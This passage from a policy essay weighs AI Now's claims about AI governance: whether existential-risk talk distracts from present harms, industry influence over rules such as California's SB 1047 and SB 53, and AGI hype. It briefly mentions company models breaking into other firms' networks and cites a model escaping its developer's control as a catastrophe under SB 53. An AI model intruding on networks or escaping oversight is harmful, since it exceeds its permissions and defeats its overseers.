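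The paper argues convincingly that general tests can't show whether a model is fit for war. Its claim that fear of extinction led armies to rely on those tests is poorly supported, and the arms race explains more of that reliance. AI Now's technical argument would be just as strong without this claim.

Contracts reported in September 2026 better support a narrower version of the claim. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the Pentagon scheduled AI companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about the dangers of their own future products. Khlaaf questioned whether companies whose models had recently broken into other firms' networks were fit to help build guardrails. She told The Intercept that letting AI labs take over decisions about life-or-death risks was a "subversion of democratic processes".

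Starr separates forecasting a danger from deciding how much of it to accept, and leaves the forecasting to experts. The Pentagon can reasonably ask the people who know the models best, but those people also sell the models, so it needs a second estimate from someone who doesn't. Anthropic's February 2026 policy provides for outside expert review in high-risk scenarios, as Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* notes, but the policy is still voluntary.

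## Does attention to existential risk draw attention from present harms?

Khlaaf and West suspect that fear of extinction weakened military standards. This is an instance of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention or resources for present harms. In 2023, AI Now and its allies mostly treated the hypothesis as obvious. Researchers have since tested parts of it and found little support for the simplest part, that frightening headlines make the public care less about present harms. AI Now cares more about what governments and funders do over several years, and there is much less evidence about that.

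### What extinction might crowd out

The complaint that existential risk draws attention from present harms is older than ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford, who later co-founded AI Now, and Ryan Calo as the origin of the worry that misguided fears about AI could divert resources.

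Meredith Whittaker, the other founder, gave the best-known version in June 2023, when she said people were using "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack the discussion of what regulation needs to solve. She told the news site Context that month that researchers had carefully documented the harms of existing systems and were "piling up the receipts". A few weeks earlier, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, she had told Fast Company that his alarm distracted from more pressing threats.

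In an interview with *The Atlantic*, quoted on the AI Now Institute's website, Amba Kak said that talk of existential risk distracted from what "really scares these companies", which was "regulation today".

Their allies worried about other kinds of attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and helped expose racial bias in facial recognition, argued in October 2023 that playing down existing harms in favor of hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The editors of *Nature*, in the editorial that the AI Now Institute excerpted, thought doomsday talk encouraged countries to compete over AI, which helps tech firms attract investment and resist regulation. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that critics like these wanted to push the question of extinction aside.

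*Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a post on BMJ's medical ethics blog, describes a psychological effect in which bias and invasions of privacy look trivial next to human annihilation. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, makes a milder criticism in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence and AGI receive when highly capable models already need governing.

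Some AI executives have also argued that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) mentions Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, who called it "an absurd use of our time" to spend all of it debating extinction. This complicates Kak's suspicion that companies benefit from the distraction, since some of their executives evidently preferred to discuss other topics.

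### The argument from finite attention

Most of these critics asserted that talk of extinction was a distraction without explaining how. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a group of AI researchers that includes a Google vice president, gave an explanation in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Their argument starts from the limits on institutions. A government passes only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose between problems. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate settles on a few subjects at a time.

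If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it takes priority over every other problem. Richards and colleagues point out that people don't normally set priorities this way. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is so unlikely.

Which risks take priority affects what the rules look like. Limits on releasing AI models openly might make sense to someone trying to prevent a rogue superintelligence. But they could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly, two of AI Now's main concerns.

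The argument's weak point is its assumption that worry about extinction takes attention away from bias or surveillance. If attention is finite, that worry must displace something, but it could be a subject unrelated to AI. Worry about one danger of a technology can also make people curious about its other dangers. AI Now got some of its own attention this way. Myers West and Kak opened their *Atlantic* essay on present harms with the extinction statement, and Kak used the Bletchley summit to talk about corporate power.

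Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritizing extinction risk may hurt work on known harms but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour a regulator spends on hiring software is also an hour not spent on biological weapons. The asymmetry comes from two of their other beliefs, that a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely and that fixing present problems would help prevent one anyway. A safety researcher who rejects the first belief has little reason to accept the asymmetry.

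### Do extinction headlines change what people worry about?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis on the public in three online survey experiments in 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, so the total was 10,800 people.

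In each study, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in writing.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The main measures were:

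- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem, or to be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the problem is to happen within ten years.
- Impact: how significant the problem would be if it happened.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were right, they should also have lowered ratings of present harms. The table gives their effect on those ratings.

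| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

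A p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. The adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, since running more tests makes a chance finding more likely. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

Only one result favors the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted p-value just missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance. This is the effect the BMJ post describes, in which ordinary harms seem less serious compared with annihilation. But the third study repeated the measure with more people and found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance.

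The evidence that extinction headlines increase concern about present harms isn't strong either. The one clear increase came from the capability question in the first study, and Hoes and Gilardi later realized that this question mixed up likelihood and impact. Their title says that existential-risk narratives "do not distract", but they write more carefully elsewhere that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

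Participants in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but rated the two as about equally serious if they happened. That is strange, given that existential risk includes human extinction, and it suggests that people used the ten-point scale rather loosely.

The experiments have a more basic limit as a test of the finite-attention argument. A participant can give every danger a nine, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on biological weapons can't spend that afternoon on welfare algorithms. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of speeches, summits and lobbying. A review of research on how people talk about AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding,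 expertise and regulators' attention. It discusses them alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

### How much of the news is about extinction?

Extinction does not dominate press coverage of AI's dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 English-language articles published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted the effects into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

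The researchers could not retrieve about three quarters of the articles they wanted because of paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links, and the missing articles may have differed from those in the sample. Still, a second analysis, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), also found that the press emphasized socioeconomic and environmental risks, which the analysis counted as one category. The emphasis varied by country and, in the United States, by the outlet's politics.

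Existential risk could displace other stories even with a small share of the coverage, so these rankings don't settle the matter. A better test would be whether stories about discrimination or surveillance became rarer after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after ChatGPT's release. Warnings became much more common afterward, as did references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" that didn't explain the danger. For someone wrongly cut off from benefits, this vagueness may be a bigger problem than extinction stories, because a general warning about AI doesn't identify the system to complain about.

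### Searches, followers and grants

In December 2023, the researcher Grunewald looked beyond surveys and newspapers for signs that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. He disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics. He collected five kinds of evidence and thought each was weak on its own.

The first was policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after months of publicity about extinction, but it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini, who had complained that month that legislative attention was being diverted, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. Grunewald accepted that the Bletchley summit's agenda was some evidence that existential risk crowds out present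 harms, but he gave it less weight because international summits naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming instead of litter.

Grunewald then built a statistical model of Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, controlling for interest in AI as a whole. For the AI Now Institute, the estimated effect was 0.0 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight loss of interest to a moderate gain. The estimated effect was positive for the Algorithmic Justice League (0.3) and negative for copyright (−0.3).

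Grunewald named copyright as the only possible exception among present harms, but his interval for "AI ethics" also lies below zero, from −0.24 to −0.02. Of the 14 estimates, two are clearly positive, two are clearly negative, and the other ten are compatible with no effect. He said that the causal model "is not accurate", because it assumes that no outside factor drives both kinds of interest. A news event that prompted people to look up both extinction and AI Now would violate that assumption.

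His third measure was how many Twitter followers AI critics had. Their followings seemed to grow faster during the extinction coverage, and Whittaker was among the critics whose followings jumped.

The grants are more relevant because Buolamwini had mentioned resources. The Ford Foundation gave her Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised the annual average from about $114,000 to $443,000. The Distributed AI Research Institute, another group focused on present harms, received a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in 2023. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on work of this kind.

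These grants make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely, but they don't show that attention to extinction risk had no effect. ChatGPT had made every AI issue more prominent, and the groups might have received even more without the competition. Grunewald also noted that foundations can be slow to change their priorities, and his figures end in 2023. A proper test would compare total spending on both kinds of work over many years and establish whether the money came from the same donors, because a donor worried about extinction who would never have funded work on hiring discrimination hasn't diverted money from it.

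Grunewald's last piece of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism, which he didn't find convincing. People sometimes argue that the complaint about AI must be confused because nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from the loss of birds. But air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths, and perhaps more people should worry that climate change overshadows it. The share of deaths it contributes to has fallen globally over three decades, though not in the poorest countries. That decline could have happened even if climate change had been a distraction.

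### What governments write about

Newer research on policy documents partly supports AI Now. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) used a language model to sort about 1,000 documents, mostly from the American federal government, by the risks they address. It lists the centralization of power, environmental harm, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human work among the five least-covered risks. Since 2023, AI Now has accused governments of ignoring these subjects.

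But extinction doesn't seem to have taken their place. The five most-covered risks are security vulnerabilities, failures of governance, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Loss of privacy is a present harm, and unreliable systems already wrongly deny people services. The MIT researchers suggest more ordinary explanations, such as how long officials have discussed a topic and how easily it fits existing legal concepts. Privacy regulators already have laws and staff, while nobody has equivalent resources for dealing with the devaluation of human work.

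*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 with the opinions of 272 experts. The documents covered public administration and national security extensively but gave less attention to health care and finance, which the experts considered highly vulnerable. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described measures against it in any detail.

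Hung and colleagues caution that a gap in these documents doesn't prove a gap in protection. The archive includes bills that never passed and leaves out general laws, such as those on discrimination, that also apply to AI. Their published comparison also treats the six years as a single period, so while it can show what officials neglected, it can't show whether that neglect grew after they heard about extinction risk.

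State governments may overlook present harms because they are excited about what AI could do for their economies, regardless of any concern about existential risk. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of AI committees in 18 American states and found that the reports consistently emphasized benefits over risks. Discussions of risk tended to be brief and vague.

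The British and American governments later retreated from both existential risk and bias. This is also evidence against the idea that less attention to one means more for the other, but only weak evidence, because so much else changed at the same time.

### The argument in formal terms

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, tried to put the distraction argument in its strongest form. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

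- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation.
- It leads companies to steer public debate toward future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.

According to the argument, talk of extinction distracts from real harms if it has these effects. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from those harms.

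They accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT explains the increase better than warnings about extinction do. Among politicians, they cite California governor Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. He objected that the vetoed bill overlooked dangers from smaller, specialized models, an objection AI Now might also have made. The example is now dated because California has since adopted rules for frontier developers, but those rules and the deepfake laws together show that a legislature can handle both subjects.

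Swoboda and colleagues make a weaker case against the third effect. They cite Google's embarrassment over historically inaccurate images from Gemini as evidence that companies care about immediate harms. But a company that apologizes for a failure everyone has seen may still prefer to talk to lawmakers about the distant future. The formal version of the argument also leaves out the finite-attention mechanism, which they dismiss fairly quickly by saying that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum". They rely partly on Grunewald for evidence, so their conclusion doesn't independently support his.

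They concede that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction, even if it isn't significant. For example, a regulator worried about bias might require companies to clean up their training data, while one worried about extinction might think this does nothing to reduce the main danger. The two regulators would then have to decide which requirement to enforce first.

### Can the two concerns help each other?

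Some critics have changed their minds, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. In May 2023, he had questioned the focus on extinction in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), which argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in 2025, he said he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had dropped it more than a year earlier. He thought events had supported neither the claim that individuals would be distracted nor the claim that the coalitions that influence policy would be. He said the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

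Brauner and Chan argued in 2023 that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues agree, although they reject treating extinction risk as a global priority. They would fund research on detecting manipulative AI, for instance, because it is useful now and might be useful later. An independent auditor with access to a company's models could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

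Cooperation between the two camps breaks down over measures that help with one problem and worsen the other, such as the limits on open release that Richards and colleagues mention. Better relations won't remove that conflict, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

Grunewald came to think that people should argue less about distraction and more about how large the risks are. If the chance of extinction is negligible, regulators should spend no time on it. If the chance is substantial, some diversion from other problems may be justified, just as a hospital postpones routine operations during an epidemic. People can use evidence about headlines and grants to check whether attention has shifted, but they still have to judge whether the shift was justified.

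## Do AI companies write the safety rules?

Extinction warnings could affect who writes the law even if they don't change what the public worries about. AI Now has argued since 2023 that companies use these warnings to gain a say in their own regulation. This claim is easier to check than a shift in public attention, because there are records of lobbying, donations and votes. They show that companies have held back AI laws, often by fighting bills that safety researchers supported.

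### The argument in four steps

Put together, AI Now's statements describe a sequence:

1. Companies warn that future AI could be extremely dangerous.
2. Officials treat the same companies as the leading experts on the danger.
3. Companies and officials work out a response in private.
4. The companies support rules that apply only to systems more capable than those they already sell.

Sam Altman of OpenAI gave the best-known warning in May 2023, when he told Congress that regulation of AI was "essential". AI Now Institute's *The Senate is getting a crash course on how to regulate AI* quotes Sarah Myers West, who found it ironic that the people warning of harm were "rapidly releasing into commercial use the system responsible".

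*AI's False Gods* (2025), a chapter of the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, argues that talk of AGI makes technologists the default experts on fields they don't know. Nurses and parents then have to fight for a say in how hospitals and schools use AI.

AI Now's main example of private dealing is the nine "insight forums" that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held in 2023. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024. Kak and West called them "a stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into a "closed door industry-dominated process". They wanted rules that made companies show their products were safe before release, kept the market fair and protected vulnerable people. The roadmap instead proposed $32 billion of public money for AI research and development, which they feared would strengthen the companies that own the infrastructure.

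In an interview excerpted by the AI Now Institute, Myers West pointed to the "very, very delicate phrasing" of OpenAI's calls for regulation. She said the company always asked for rules on AGI or on models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". The White House commitments similarly covered mostly models more powerful than any then on sale.

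People with very different politics share some of this suspicion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, also thinks many players benefit from "promoting a perception of crisis". But it wants the federal government to override "over-regulation by the states", and AI Now has fought to prevent such an override.

### What would count as regulatory capture?

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) say that regulatory capture requires a policy that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about through some identifiable kind of influence. By this standard, it isn't capture when a company lobbies for a good law, or when it benefits from a bad law it had no part in.

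The best evidence of capture would be a rule that changed in the direction companies wanted after they intervened, and that left the public worse off. Both the companies' influence and the harm are hard to prove. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals, so people will disagree about what counts as worse. They will also disagree about causes. At a 2025 House hearing, Democrats said that Republican leaders had killed a federal privacy bill under pressure from Big Tech, while the Republican Jay Obernolte blamed the states for standing in the way of a national privacy law.

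In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with people in government, universities and civil society. They approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the study shows how outsiders see the industry's influence.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. The term covers steering officials toward some problems and away from others, or getting them to adopt the industry's own standards and measurements. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine. AI Now's argument is mainly about agenda-setting, so the interviews give it some independent support.

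Most interviewees didn't think the industry had captured American AI policy at the time, though many worried about how much influence it had. Their main fear was that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of the three said regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because complying would cost them little and their competitors would have to do the same.

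The legal paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to expect trouble in the AI industry in particular: AI changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who recognize that they don't understand the technology turn to people who do, and those people have a commercial interest in it. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) adds that companies can use safety research methods, such as evaluations and alignment techniques, to influence future rules in their favor.

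Wei and colleagues suggest that governments hire more of their own technical experts so that they depend less on companies for information. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* draws on the history of tobacco, drug and oil companies, and points to binding rules for contacts between government and industry. Either measure might help limit influence exerted in private, but much of the industry's opposition in California was public.

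### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Companies had promised something similar in Seoul that May, but the bill would have made the promise legally binding and created a state board to oversee it.

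Much of the industry fought the bill, though it should have been close to what companies wanted if they talked about future disasters in order to get harmless rules. The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it.

The AI Now Institute gives a similar account, saying that the industry opposed "even this narrow regulatory intervention with all their might" and that Altman went from calling regulation essential to lobbying against "a minor safety provision" in just fifteen months. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned Governor Newsom about the effect on California's "innovation economy". Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

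The institute criticized the bill's opponents but did not formally endorse the bill, which it described as covering "a very narrow class of advanced models". This is consistent with its view that rules for frontier models alone fail to address most of the harm. The lack of a formal endorsement also meant that safety researchers did more than AI Now to get this law passed.

SB 1047 is a better example of capture than the Schumer forums. Companies lobbied openly against the bill, Governor Newsom vetoed it, as they had asked, and developers escaped duties that the legislature had voted to impose. The veto harmed the public only if the bill was a good one, and Newsom had his own objection, that it ignored dangerous smaller models. But anyone who supported the bill has grounds to complain about industry influence, and on this point many safety researchers are on AI Now's side.

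Two other bills fit AI Now's account more closely, because they would have made concern about safety a reason to give companies more legal protection. According to the AI Now Institute, another California bill, SB 813, proposed after the veto that companies could certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defense in court. *OpenAI policy plan*, an essay by jeanne-s that is critical of the company, reports that in 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, a state bill to shield AI laboratories from liability if their systems cause critical harm.

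### Attempts to bar state laws

The industry's allies also tried to stop the states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large tax bill, with no federal law ready to replace the state laws. Amba Kak testified against the ban on May 21. According to the U.S. House of Representatives record, the other three witnesses, from the US Chamber of Commerce, the R Street Institute and the investment firm General Catalyst, all supported a moratorium, though General Catalyst's representative had caveats.

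Kak talked almost entirely about present harms. She said an automated system in Arkansas had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people, and another in Michigan had falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. About half of the AI bills proposed in the states dealt with deepfakes, she said, and others only required companies to tell people when AI affected their healthcare, education or employment. She wanted Congress to treat such measures as a minimum.

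The best argument for the ban appealed to one of AI Now's concerns, the dominance of a few companies. Obernolte said that state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year. He argued that big companies could afford to comply with all of them but "two innovators in a garage" could not. This is a reasonable worry about rules that apply to everyone, but a poor argument against laws that cover only the richest developers. Kak replied to the broader point in her testimony, saying that small AI firms already depend on the big ones for computing power and access to customers.

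In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In comments excerpted by the AI Now Institute, Kak saw "a much broader and more diverse coalition" forming in support of regulation. The coalition included people who worry about catastrophe. Encode, an advocacy group that worked for frontier AI laws in California and New York, also campaigned against federal attempts to override state rules. Kak warned that the coalition would agree more easily on what it opposed than on what it wanted.

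In June 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan revived the idea in a milder form, with a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the bill would also put existing federal programs into law. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan had attacked the ten-year ban at the hearing where Kak testified, so overriding state laws had gained at least one former opponent.

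The dispute was still going on in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, had contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025. Wei and colleagues list weak federal policies that displace state ones among the possible results of capture. By that standard, a federal law as strict as the state laws would not be a concern, but the ten-year ban would have displaced them without setting any federal rules.

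### Lobbying and election money

Companies have far more lobbyists than their critics do. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry organizations hired 85% of them. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft spent millions more on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*.

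Election spending followed, mainly through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supported light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

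A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money not go toward elections. Anthropic's Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First.

The networks backed opposite sides in a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June 2026. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge gives a slightly lower total for both sides, $21.3 million, which is still more than two fifths of what the networks spent on all primaries.

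Bores lost, although the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November, most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races lost. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The observers he interviewed thought the industry had noticed how unpopular it was.

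Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described the industry-backed super PACs as trying to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. Election results may understate what their money achieved, because a legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may quietly drop a bill.

The Bores race partly weakens AI Now's argument and partly supports it. Industry donors spent millions to defeat Bores, who wrote a frontier safety law, so they evidently didn't regard such laws as harmless. But Bores' defenders also relied on a network with significant backing from an AI company, so people who had made their money from AI were funding both of the views on AI regulation that voters could choose between.

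### What the surviving laws require

California passed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, a year after the SB 1047 veto. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the country's first frontier AI safety law and describes SB 1047 as the stricter version. The table compares the two.

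| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopt one before training | Publish one and follow it |
| Shutdown mechanism | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required, but companies must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Oversight | New state board | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services |

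SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a frontier safety framework, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of their annual revenue.

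AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, acknowledges that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". Under the law, each company still chooses its own risk thresholds and can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have made Anthropic keep its pledge to pause.

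However, SB 53 goes further than the voluntary commitments. A company now breaks the law if it makes a misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law also doesn't exempt models already on sale, as the White House commitments did, so Myers West's complaint about thresholds applies less to it.

Her colleagues' complaint about neglected harms still holds. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The harm to the 40,000 people in Michigan wouldn't meet that definition. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, which would include many of the military uses that worry Heidy Khlaaf.

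New York's RAISE Act was already similar in scope to Wiener's bill when he rewrote it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The framework requirement again follows existing practice, but the reporting deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

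Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law resembles the other two, but it is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators in voluntarily and on terms they negotiated, whereas SB 315 makes an annual audit a legal duty. This restores one of the requirements that California lost with SB 1047.

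### Rules the companies could accept

Safety researchers can fairly reply to AI Now that they asked for binding rules, which the industry fought. Supporters of California's SB 53 included the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and other safety groups, as well as the state's labor federation and the service workers' union SEIU California. The opponents included the state's Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, and AI Now was not listed on either side.

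No frontier AI company appeared on either list under its own name, but their absence is weak evidence of what they wanted. Trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and colleagues, and member companies can benefit without saying anything themselves. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

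AI Now would probably answer that the laws that survived are the ones companies could accept. AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* quotes Kak telling a reporter that public fear of AI had made it impossible for technology executives to oppose every rule, so their next best move was "to place yourself in the driver's seat". SB 53's sponsors gave this view some support when they told legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The sponsors had an obvious reason to make the bill sound easy to comply with, but their description is close to what the former congressional staffer had predicted.

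AI Now's argument is weakest in the role it gives to existential risk. In California and in Congress, opponents of regulation mostly talked about innovation, start-ups and competition with China, whether the law in question dealt with catastrophe or discrimination. *AI's False Gods* itself describes how companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 but the industry later came to treat regulation as a threat to innovation. By 2025, the people warning about extinction were more often asking for rules that the industry's lobbyists were trying to stop.

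Companies have had more success blocking rules than writing them, and the Illinois audits suggest that even their power to block rules has limits. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and a federal law like the one Obernolte and Trahan drafted could override them before then.

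## Do warnings about existential risk justify building larger AI systems?

Extinction warnings might help companies raise money even when they fail to win them the laws they want. At Bletchley, Amba Kak complained that people discussed ever larger models as though they were inevitable. In 2025, AI Now argued that the people who fear these models help make them seem inevitable.

### Promise and fear

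AI Now makes this argument in "The AGI Mythology", part of its report *Artificial Power*. The institute says the term AGI dates from 1997, when it described an alternative to "expert systems", programs that followed fixed rules in one narrow field. Companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

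AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that is supposed to solve every problem takes priority over any other solution. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centers. He argued that people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change, so the best hope is to build more data centers and let AGI deal with it.

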